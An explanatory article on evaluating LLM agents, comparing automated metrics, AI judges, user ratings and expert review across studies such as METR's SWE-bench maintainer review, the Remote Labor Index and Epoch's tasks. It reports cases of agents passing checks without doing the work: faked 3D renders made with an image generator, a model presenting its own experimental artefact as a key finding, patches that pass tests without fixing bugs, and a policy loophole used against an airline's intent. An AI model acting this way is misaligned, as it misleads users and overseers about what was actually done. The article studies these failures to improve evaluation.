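# Human feedback as a complement to automated metrics for evaluating LLM agents

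## Automated metrics and human feedback: what each measures

An agent is a language model that uses tools over several steps to carry out a user's request, such as looking up an account, changing a booking or editing a program. Developers use automated metrics and human feedback to find out whether an agent does its job and whether the latest version does it better than the one before. An automated metric is any score produced without a person judging the particular answer. Human feedback is a person's judgement of that answer, which may come from the user the agent served or from a qualified reviewer. The two often disagree, partly because they are based on different information.

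### A refund that passes every check

A customer has two recent orders from an online shop, a $60 kettle and a $38 lamp. The lamp arrived broken, and the customer writes in, annoyed, to ask for a refund. The support agent apologises, confirms the customer's identity, reads the refund policy, refunds the kettle instead of the lamp, sends a confirmation and closes the ticket, all in seven turns.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, sketches a set of checks for this kind of task. The ticket must be marked "resolved" and the refund "processed". The agent must have called the tools that verify identity, issue a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation, and it must finish within ten turns. A second language model grades whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and kept to what the policy lookup returned. The kettle refund can pass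 all these checks even though the customer has not been refunded for the broken lamp.

No check in the list depends on the order number. Anthropic offers the list as an illustration of grader types, and a careful developer would add the missing rule. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes such a rule. One language model plays the customer, the agent under test serves that customer, and a program compares the shop's database at the end with the single correct final state, including the order number. The kettle refund would fail this comparison. But Yao and colleagues could write the rule only because they also wrote the customer's instructions, which they refined until only one final database state could be correct. With a live customer, nobody has recorded beforehand which order the refund belongs to, so the agent has to find out from the customer.

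The kettle refund is a common type of error. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failures of an agent built on GPT-4o and found that 55% came from a wrong detail in a tool call or wrong information given to the customer. In the tool-call cases, the agent usually chose the right kind of tool but filled in a field incorrectly. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so that rate is out of date.

The transcript is the full record of what the user and the agent said and did in one session, including tool calls. The outcome is the state of the world after the session. Anthropic gives the example of an agent whose last message says a flight has been booked. That message is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the refund case, the transcript ends with a courteous confirmation, and the outcome is a credit for a kettle.

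### Automated metrics and what they need in advance

Early automated metrics for text compare an answer with a reference answer that a person wrote beforehand. BLEU, from 2002, does this for translations. It calculates the fraction of the translation's words that also occur in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, averages the four fractions, and lowers the score if the translation is too short.

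Suppose the reference is "Your full refund for the lamp is on its way" and the agent writes "kettle" instead of "lamp". Nine of the ten words match, as do seven of nine two-word sequences, five of eight three-word sequences and three of seven four-word sequences. The geometric mean of these fractions is 0.66, a high score even though the sentence is about the wrong order. "We have sent back everything you paid for that broken lamp" is correct, but it scores zero as a single sentence because it shares only two words with the reference and no two-word sequences.

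*ROUGE* (2004) applies the same idea to summaries. It counts the runs, sequences and pairs of words that a summary shares with human-written references, emphasizing recall, or how much of the reference the summary covers. Both metrics take little compute and give repeatable results, and they suited tasks where the only output was text. For an agent, they measure how closely the wording of a message matches a reference that someone must already have written.

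A code-based grader is a program that passes or fails an answer by fixed criteria, such as software tests, a search for a string in the reply, or a comparison of database records. In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and to know how much each of two options would save. The agent passes only if its replies contain "54.04" and "41.64" and the only change to the database is the return of the bottle from the right order, with the refund going to the right credit card.

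Such rules can fail agents that were right and pass agents that were wrong. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts read transcripts that existing benchmarks had graded. In one, a customer who was cancelling two flight reservations asked what the other upcoming flights would cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but was graded as failing because the rule required "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another session, from the retail part of the same benchmark family, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent passed the customer to a human without using the return tool. It was graded as passing because the expected database happened to be unchanged.

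Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case of that second weakness in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. An agent that returns only empty replies passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. In the tasks it passes, the correct response is to refuse a request, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and refusing leaves the database in the same state as doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues set two requirements that a pass rate does not guarantee: only an agent with the ability being tested should be able to solve the task, and a passing grade should mean that the task succeeded. Software benchmarks can fail the second requirement, because a faulty patch passes whenever the tests miss the case it breaks.

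An AI judge is a language model that scores an answer or chooses the better of two, an arrangement that researchers often call LLM-as-a-judge. It needs neither a reference nor an exact rule, but it does need a rubric: a written account of what a good answer contains. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the basic arrangement as

ŷ = J(x, C)

where x is the thing under evaluation, C is whatever material the developer supplies alongside it, and ŷ is the verdict. Nothing outside x and C can affect the verdict, except what the model happened to know already. If the judge receives the conversation but not the record of which order the refund tool touched, no amount of intelligence will let it tell the lamp from the kettle. Some newer judges can query the database or rerun the code before they decide, which removes part of this limit.

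*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) gives an idea of how much an AI judge's verdicts depend on the evidence it sees and the rubric it applies. The study used simulated customer-service sessions from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and 40.2% of them had failed according to the benchmark's checks. When the judge saw the tool calls and the customer's goal and was asked about policy and resolution, 20.0% of the sessions it accepted had failed. When it saw neither the tool calls nor the task and was asked only how the conversation would have felt to a shopper, 32.7% of the sessions it found satisfying had failed, not far below the rate for the whole pool. Because both the evidence and the instructions differed, the comparison can't separate their effects.

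### Where human judgements come from

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a user gives deliberately, such as a thumbs-down, star rating, comment or bug report. It needs no reference, rule or rubric because users compare the answer with what they wanted to achieve. Only a small share of users give explicit feedback, which can introduce selection bias if they differ from the users who don't.

Implicit feedback is a judgement the developer infers from what users do or say next. A user who rephrases the same request was probably dissatisfied with the first answer, and a programmer who keeps the agent's code was probably satisfied with it. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites two earlier studies to support the claim that a real user's next message carries signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. But the inference can easily be wrong. The customer with the kettle refund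 may thank the agent and leave, which looks the same in the logs as a customer who got what they came for.

Expert review is grading by people who are qualified in the task but are not the user being served. It is slow. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) employed three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, to confirm or reject errors that AI judges had already flagged in agents' transcripts. Even this limited task took about 20 minutes on average for a customer-support transcript and about 30 for a data-science one. Experts usually have a standard to grade against, and they can notice when an agent breaks a policy that the customer has never heard of. Like the AI judge, they depend on what the developer shows them.

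### Four questions that run together

When people ask whether an agent's answer was good, they may mean any of four things. In the refund case they look like this:

- Was the answer correct? The refund should have gone to the lamp, for $38. This is a matter of fact, and a program can settle it if someone has recorded the facts.
- Did the user like it? The customer might well give five stars to a quick, kind reply, at least until the bank statement arrives.
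- Did an expert accept it? A support manager might reject even a correct lamp refund because the agent skipped a step that the shop requires.
- Was the user better off? That depends on whether the money came, whether the customer had to write in again, and what would have happened without the agent.

Satisfaction ratings and task success can diverge in practice. Bodhwani and colleagues asked three people to rate 150 transcripts without knowing whether the task had succeeded. The panel found 40 of the conversations satisfying (at least 5 on a 7-point scale), but 23 of those 40 (57.5%) had failed the customer's task, almost the same as the failure rate in the whole sample (57.3%). The panel's satisfaction was therefore essentially no guide to whether customers got what they asked for. Forty conversations is a small sample, and the raters were reading other people's conversations, so the finding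 may not carry over to customers with money at stake.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, came closer to real users by recruiting 451 people to play the customer in τ-bench's tasks and asking each one afterwards whether the agent had succeeded. Participants rated 70.6% of the sessions that failed the database check as successful, and 33% of the sessions that passed it as unsuccessful or only partly successful. These percentages do not separate errors in the check from errors by participants. Some of the disagreements must be errors in the check, given the faults that Zhu and colleagues had found in the benchmark, but a participant who never sees the database can also miss a refund to the wrong order.

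An agent can also reach the correct result in a way that an expert would not accept. In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. They graded the outcome and the procedure separately, using code to check the order of events and an AI judge with a checklist to check the wording. Of 840 runs, 69.3% reached the right final state, but only 13.8% also followed the required procedure. For example, US rules require a bank that demands written confirmation of a disputed charge to tell the customer so. An agent might file the dispute perfectly but leave this out. A compliance officer would object, even though the customer would have no reason to complain that day. The failures are breaches of the rules as encoded in the benchmark, and Yu and colleagues do not present them as legal findings.

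The first and fourth questions can even have conflicting answers. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the answer the benchmark expected.

### What a user knows that a grader lacks

Transcripts leave out some of what determines whether an answer helped. The customer may have wanted the lamp for a dinner on Saturday, so a replacement by Friday would have been better than any refund. People leave out such goals because they seem obvious, and agents are not good at asking about them. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users, found that only 24% of the agents' 609 clarifying questions were aimed at a requirement the user had left out.

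Users also have information about their situation that the grader lacks. The card on file may belong to a former partner, or a bug fix that passes every test may conflict with a change a colleague is making this week. Users later find out whether the money arrived or the bug came back, which is information that a grader run at the end of the session cannot have.

A customer asked to rate a refund chat as it closes can't yet check whether the refund went through and has only the agent's word for it. Users also tend not to see the agent's tool calls or know the policy it should follow. Their judgement is therefore best informed about the goal and less informed about the procedure, while how well they can judge the outcome depends a good deal on when they are asked.

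### How to measure agreement between graders

Because each grader has blind spots, researchers check graders against each other, most often an AI judge against people. The simplest figure is the share of answers on which two graders give the same verdict. It flatters them, because two graders who pass most answers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, gives the standard formula:

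κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each grader passes an answer. Take 100 answers, of which each grader passes 70:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grader A passes | 60 | 10 |
| Grader A fails | 10 | 20 |

The two graders agree on 80 of the 100 answers, so P_o is 0.80. If each had passed 70% of the answers at random, both would pass an answer 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both would fail it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so P_e is 0.58. Kappa is then 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, which is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. *LAMUS* (2026), a study of legal texts, reprints a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. The scale calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though these labels are only a convention.

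The gap between raw agreement and kappa appears in real data. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI judges in medicine, found a median raw agreement with experts of 0.83 across 13 studies. It also describes a case where raw agreement was 0.80 but kappa was only 0.59.

Kappa has its own weakness. When one verdict dominates, it can be low even if the graders usually agree. Suppose each grader passes 90 of the 100 answers and they still agree on 80, but never fail the same one. Chance agreement is now 0.82, and kappa is −0.11. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* reports a similar pattern, in which one AI judge scored 0.85 against human labels on one type of violation and just below zero on two types that agents rarely committed. A low kappa on a rare failure may therefore reflect only a handful of cases, so it helps to check the table of counts before blaming the judge.

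People also disagree with each other, so the rate at which they agree is a sensible yardstick for an automated judge. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests AI systems for undesirable behaviour towards users. On its rubric, an AI judge agreed with six human annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), nearly as often as pairs of annotators agreed with each other (88.9%, kappa 0.76).

High agreement between graders does not show which of the four questions they were answering. In the study by Bodhwani and colleagues, two AI judges closely tracked the human panel's satisfaction, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. But the panel's satisfaction had a correlation of −0.15 with whether the customer's task succeeded.

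## Expert reviewers and automated graders on the same work

The three people who rated shopping conversations for Bodhwani and colleagues could tell whether the agent was pleasant, but they had much less evidence of whether it had done the job. People who do an agent's kind of work for a living can check much more. Several organisations have asked such people to grade agents' work that an automated grader had also scored, and the two sets of scores can differ enough to change conclusions about the agents.

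### Code changes that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems reported in 12 open-source software projects. For each problem, the agent receives the report and the project's code from that time, and writes a change to the code. A code-based grader then runs tests, and the agent succeeds if they pass. In a live project, the change would also need approval from a maintainer, one of the people who look after the project and decide what goes into it.

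In March 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published a comparison of the two standards. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). The three projects supply 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to see whether good work was failing the tests.

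The maintainers reviewed the code on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it. They either accepted each change or requested revisions, giving a main reason. They also estimated each change's progress, from 0 to 100%, towards being ready to merge (add to the project).

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes, the original solutions that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so about a third of the changes that had passed one expert review failed the next. Most of the rejected changes seem to have been close to acceptable. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or more.

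METR used the 68% as a baseline for the agents. If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's changes, then

adjusted score = agent's acceptance rate / human acceptance rate = 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%

Dividing by the baseline acceptance rate corrects for good changes that maintainers reject. Suppose maintainers reject 32% of good changes as a matter of taste and never accept a bad one. If half of an agent's changes are good, they would accept 34% of its changes, and dividing by 0.68 gives back the true 50%. This assumes that maintainers are equally strict with good agent code and good human code, but they could be stricter with either. METR points out, for example, that the maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes, which would raise the baseline and lower the agents' adjusted scores.

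The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from 47 changes. A standard 95% interval around it runs from about 54% to 80%, so the example agent's adjusted score could be anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR's published intervals don't include this error.

After adjusting for the maintainers' general strictness, their acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate (standard error 2.7), which means they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment the gap is 34.9 points, so general strictness accounts for a little under a third of it. The gap appeared in all three projects, and it remained under a more lenient standard that counted a change as good if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable.

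### Why maintainers turned the code away

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some changes did not fix the reported problem, and some fixed it but broke other code. Better tests could have caught both kinds of failure. Other changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which no test of a program's behavior can catch.

The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4 then gained little in acceptance. It improved mainly on problems where the earlier model had failed the tests, and its own changes fell short only on code quality. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 passed the tests on 60, 63 and 61 of 95 problems, so pass rates would not have helped a developer choose among them. However, maintainers found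 Claude Sonnet 4.5's code noticeably better than Claude Opus 4's, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

METR thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the quality problems, so it does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. Other conditions favored the agents. METR removed stray debugging files before the review and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests. It also told them that the changes had passed an automated grader, because the project's usual automatic checks would not run on old versions of the code. If this made any maintainers more lenient, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

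The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was released in September 2025, and several generations have followed, so the size of the gap for current agents is unknown. It is also unclear from METR's data whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but with a standard error of 5.5 points, the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn alone the trend was reversed.

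### The Remote Labor Index and its AI judge

Tests can check code, but nobody can write a program that decides whether an animated advertisement would satisfy the client who ordered it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents can complete such freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. The index's 240 projects come from fields such as architecture, 3D design, animation, audio and data analysis. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and a paid professional's finished work. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the agent's to be at least as good.

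This is expensive, and it gets more so as agents produce more elaborate work. The Center for AI Safety therefore built an AI judge, an agent that opens both deliverables in real applications, inspects them as a client would and decides whether the AI's version is acceptable. The builders calibrated it on four earlier models. People had accepted 3.3% of those models' deliverables taken together, and the builders tuned a single cut-off until the judge accepted about the same share. Then they ran it on two newer models that had played no part in the tuning:

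| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge | Overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) | 2.3 times |
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1 |

The overestimate persisted when they varied the cut-off within a reasonable range.

A little algebra helps to show what went wrong. Let *a* be the share of deliverables that are really acceptable, *f* the rate at which the grader fails acceptable work and *g* the rate at which it passes unacceptable work. The score that the grader reports is

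reported score = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g

If the human verdicts are correct, only 6.25% of GPT-5.5's deliverables were good (*a* = 0.0625). Even if the judge passed every good one, it must also have passed at least 28 of the 225 bad ones, so the share of bad work it passed (*g*) was at least 12%. The same calculation gives at least 11% for Opus 4.8. For the earlier models, *g* can't have been much above 3%, because the judge passed only about 3% of all their deliverables. The judge therefore became roughly four times as likely to pass bad work, and the likeliest explanation is that the newer models' bad work looked better.

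The calibration could not have prevented this. Tuning a cut-off sets how many deliverables a judge accepts, so the judge could accept 3.3% of them and still choose quite different projects from the ones people accepted. Such mistakes stayed rare as long as few deliverables looked professional.

One of the projects shows how a bad deliverable can look good. The client wanted a floor plan, some furniture layouts and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. A render is a picture computed from a 3D model, so it shows the client what the model contains. GPT-5.5 instead made an attractive picture of a bathroom with an image generator, and the 3D model it delivered was malformed and had no textures. To catch the fake, a judge has to open the model in professional software, navigate it and inspect the geometry.

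The Center for AI Safety argues that the judge failed because operating such software is among the things current agents do worst, so the judge has the same weakness as the agents it grades. A 3D model is hard to check because the evidence is inside a file that takes skill to open and read. People often defend AI judges by saying that checking work is easier than doing it, but this is much less true of a 3D model than of a sudoku, whose solution is easy to verify.

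A second possible cause, which the published comparison does not test, is that the newer models' deliverables had already been revised to satisfy an AI reviewer. These models ran in a stronger setup in which a separate critic agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. This improved the work, but another AI reviewer may well miss the same flaws the critic missed.

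The judge was better at ranking the models. Its ordering had a Spearman correlation (a rank correlation) of 0.90 with the human one, and it also placed both new models well above the older ones. A high correlation means less when there are few models (with five, swapping one pair of neighbours gives exactly 0.90), and it ignores the size of the gaps between them. Human evaluators accepted a third more projects from Opus 4.8 than from GPT-5.5, while the judge accepted nearly the same number from each, 45 and 43. A developer could use this judge as a rough guide to whether a new version is better than an old one if the difference is large, but not to estimate how many clients would accept the work.

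Scores on the index have since risen from 2.5% for the best agent when it appeared in October 2025 to 15.8% for the later Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. As agents produce more acceptable work, wrongly accepted work inflates their scores proportionally less. If the judge still passed 12% of bad deliverables and failed no good ones, it would report about 48% for a model at 41.3%, a much smaller exaggeration than threefold. But *g* may not stay at 12%, since it rose a lot the last time the models improved.

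### Partial credit on office work

The Remote Labor Index gives no credit for a deliverable that is nearly good enough. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tried a finer measure on tasks from its own staff's work. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

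In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on the rubrics that Epoch would apply to an employee. They warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation. If a colleague had handed in the same work, every task would have been sent back for revision or rejected, and the items that models satisfy may be the easier ones.

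One of their examples shows how much the remaining third can matter. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on some other models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This work could earn most of the marks on a rubric with separate items for running the experiment, analysing the data and writing a clear report. A researcher would say that the main result is an artefact and that the report does more harm than good until someone notices the error.

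Expert grading also separated two models that benchmarks rated about equally. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's employee standard, including these two, which were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score combining many benchmarks. On the hand-graded tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. A month earlier, the pattern was almost the reverse. Mantell and Stewart put GPT-6 Astra three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, but the two models tied on the work tasks.

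Some of this will be chance. The October average covered only 11 tasks, so if each counted equally, a single task could move a model's score by up to nine points. The tasks also come from one organisation with strong preferences about charts. Still, 17 points is a large difference for an index not to show, and it matters to anyone who uses one to pick a model for research work.

Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by humans. An AI judge with that preference will pass bad work even if it can open the files, so giving it better tools would not help.

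Automated grading compares more favourably with expert review on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from a range of professions. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI found that its grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. OpenAI still calls the grader "not a full substitute" for industry experts.

A five-point difference in agreement can occur alongside a threefold exaggeration because an agreement rate does not show which way the disagreements fall. Suppose a grader differs from an expert on 5 deliverables in every 100. If the errors go both ways, they largely cancel in the model's overall score. If all five are bad deliverables that the grader passed, a model with a true acceptance rate of 6% will appear to have 11%. This is another reason to look at the table of counts as well as the agreement rate.

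### Good work that graders failed

In the cases so far the automated grader was too generous, but graders can also be too strict, sometimes by a very large margin. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. Anthropic's guide for engineers, the source of the refund checks in the previous section, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on it. A researcher at the company then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved random steps that made the expected figure impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and ran the model in a less restrictive scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps), it scored 95%.

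Anthropic changed the grading and the scaffold together, so the 53-point gain can't be divided between them. Some of it may be real improvement, with the agent doing better because it had more freedom. But anyone who trusted the 42% score would have concluded that the model failed at most of this work, and a person reading the failed answers could see that this conclusion was wrong.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a much larger search for such faults. OpenAI had earlier found that SWE-bench Verified suffered from design flaws and contamination, meaning that models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training. It advised developers to move to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and then audited that one too. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to the code investigated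 each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. In a second review, five experienced software engineers examined every flagged task, forming their own view before they saw the filter's analysis.

The investigation with AI agents counted 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken, and the engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The true figure could be higher, since neither group looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

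Most of the kinds of fault that OpenAI describes make good work fail. Some tests require details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Some prompts leave out a requirement that the hidden tests enforce, and a few point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. The remaining kind of fault lets incomplete work pass because the tests cover too little of the requested feature. Developers originally wrote these tests to check one specific change, and could ask each other about anything unclear.

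The scores suggest that both kinds of error are present. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the broken ones would score 70%. Frontier models have reached 80.3%, so broken tasks that they pass must make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Tests that check too little probably explain some of these passes. A model may also guess an unstated detail correctly or remember it from training.

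Errors of this sort matter more as agents improve. Eight months earlier, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro was 23.3%, and most failures could easily have been the models' fault. At a pass rate of 80.3%, a model fails fewer than a fifth of the tasks, and many of those may be impossible to pass honestly. In the formula above, the reported score depends mostly on *g*, the bad work that gets through, when *a* is small, and mostly on *f*, the good work that is rejected, when *a* is close to 1. Developers should therefore have experts review a weak agent's passes and a strong agent's failures.

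To check the failures in its own study, METR had the maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. They found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid change, which METR took as support for treating every failed change as a bad one. But the sample is so small that the true rate could be as high as 19%, and OpenAI's criticisms of SWE-bench Verified are a reason not to rely on the observed rate of one in 27. If the tests reject more good work than METR assumed, the true gap is smaller than 24 points, because maintainers would have accepted some of the changes that METR counted as failures under both standards.

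It is harder to say whether the agent or the benchmark was wrong when τ²-bench failed Claude Opus 4.5 for using a loophole in an airline's policy. The customer wanted to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy does not allow, and the benchmark's designers expected the agent to refuse. Anthropic explained the model's workaround when it released Claude Opus 4.5. The policy did allow customers to upgrade to a better cabin, where tickets could be changed, so the agent proposed upgrading the ticket first and then moving the flight. This broke no written rule and would get the customer the new flight.

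The customer would surely be happy with this solution, but an airline manager might not be. If the airline sells a cheap ticket that isn't supposed to be changed, an agent that shows every customer how to get around the restriction is costing it money, and the manager would likely rewrite the policy. The grader was wrong about what the rules permitted, but no one can tell from the benchmark whether it was also wrong about what the airline wanted.

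### How far experts agree, and whose interests they represent

In most of these comparisons, human judgements served as the truth, but they are noisy. The clearest example is the 47 human-written changes, all of which had passed a real review, though about 15 failed METR's. In OpenAI's audit, the engineers and the AI-assisted review gave overlapping descriptions of the fault in 74% of the cases where the AI-assisted review had named a category. They differed most over tests that checked too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the AI-assisted review in 4.1%. The GDPval result also rests on the premise that experts disagree with each other.

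Noise in the experts' judgments does not fully explain the large gaps. After METR measured the maintainers' strictness and subtracted its effect, a gap of 24 points remained. The Remote Labor Index's automated judge accepted 43 projects where people accepted 15, and the evaluators would have had to be too harsh remarkably often to account for the other 28. But noise does make expert reviews less useful for close comparisons. If two versions of an agent differ by three or four points, a few dozen expert reviews will not show which is better. A test suite that runs thousands of times might, if its faults affect both versions equally.

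Experts' standards can also change. METR notes that maintainers may come to expect different things as agents write and review more of the code in their projects. The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments could then narrow or widen even if the agents stay the same.

An expert's verdict may also differ from a user's. A maintainer who rejects a working change because it is verbose is protecting the people who will have to read that code for years, but the person who reported the bug would probably be content with the fix. METR's "code quality" rejections are failures by the project's standard, but many of them would count as successes by the reporter's. Maintainer and reporter would both object to the changes that were rejected for not fixing the problem.

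Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index stand in for clients and judge whether an agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. This demanding standard is the same for every project, although clients differ in whether they would accept slightly worse work. The Center for AI Safety allowed a default budget of $50 per project, and $150 for Fable 5. Some clients would accept a slightly worse logo for $50 rather than pay a designer's full fee, but a client who needs a bathroom built from the drawings would have no use for a plan that is slightly wrong.

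Epoch's tasks come closest to combining the roles of grader and user, because Epoch would itself use the work it grades. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The average on the remaining tasks therefore understates how well the models do across all of Epoch's work. Epoch has also acted on its judgement of the charts by partly automating that step in its daily work.

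## Ratings and reactions recorded by deployed assistants

An expert reviewer can take half an hour to read a single transcript, so experts can review only a tiny fraction of what a popular assistant produces. Users react to far more of this output, and the developer's usage logs record their reactions. These reactions cost almost nothing to collect, but they come from a self-selected group of users and are often hard to interpret.

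### What the logs contain

A usage log contains a timestamped transcript of each session and records what users click, such as a thumbs-down or a request for another answer. Over time, it also shows which users returned.

Users rarely give explicit ratings. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. The 372 developers in the sample sent it about 36,000 messages in some 6,300 conversations, but rated only about 200 of its replies, or 0.6%. The rate is higher on some products, such as the coding agent OpenHands, where it is about 5%.

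To get more out of the logs, Nam and colleagues had a language model read each message that followed a reply and rate how positive or negative it sounded. The model labelled about 7% of all messages negative and 1% positive, which gave them 13 times as many judgements as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. At first it mistook many pasted error messages for complaints. The researchers fixed this by using a second prompt to separate the developer's words from the pasted text, then scoring only the developer's words.

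Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs in 75% of cases. Agreement was highest for negative messages (85%). For neutral messages, which make up three-quarters of the log, the labels differed a quarter of the time. If that error rate holds across the whole log, the method misses more feedback than it finds.

It also can't be used when a conversation ends after one reply, as about a third of these did. An assistant that got everything right the first time would receive very little feedback of this kind.

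### Who leaves a rating

Selection bias in ratings can be large. Suppose an assistant handles 100,000 sessions and 10% of them are bad. Users rate 8% of the bad sessions, always with a thumbs-down, and 2% of the rest, always with a thumbs-up. About 31% of the ratings would then be negative, roughly three times the share of bad sessions.

| | Sessions | Share who rate | Ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
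| Bad sessions | 10,000 | 8% | 800 thumbs-down |
| Other sessions | 90,000 | 2% | 1,800 thumbs-up |

Thumbs-down make up 800 of the 2,600 ratings, or 31%, about three times the true share of bad sessions. If the developer changes the prompt so that the assistant ends successful sessions more warmly, and satisfied users become twice as likely to rate, they leave 3,600 thumbs-up instead of 1,800. The thumbs-down share then falls to 800 out of 4,400, or 18%, although the assistant is no better.

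In general, if *b* is the share of bad sessions, *p* the rating rate after bad sessions and *q* the rating rate after the others, then

thumbs-down share = bp / (bp + (1 − b)q)

A developer who knew that dissatisfied users were four times as likely to rate could work backwards from 31% to the true 10%. But the new prompt changed that ratio from four to two. A developer who still assumed four would calculate 5% bad sessions and wrongly conclude that the failure rate had halved.

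Collecting more ratings does not correct this error, which is the same at any sample size. An A/B test, which randomly assigns sessions to the old and new versions, does not correct it either, because the new prompt itself changes who rates. Counting thumbs-down per session is safer, and in this example that rate stays at 0.8%. But it would also mislead if a change made unhappy users more or less likely to rate. A jump in the overall rating rate, here from 2.6% to 4.4%, is a warning that the two sets of ratings may not be comparable.

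The bias can also favour the assistant. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, compared two kinds of feedback on Microsoft's Bing Copilot over one week. Users gave more positive feedback through the thumbs buttons and more negative feedback in what they wrote, so a team's assessment of the product would depend on which kind it used.

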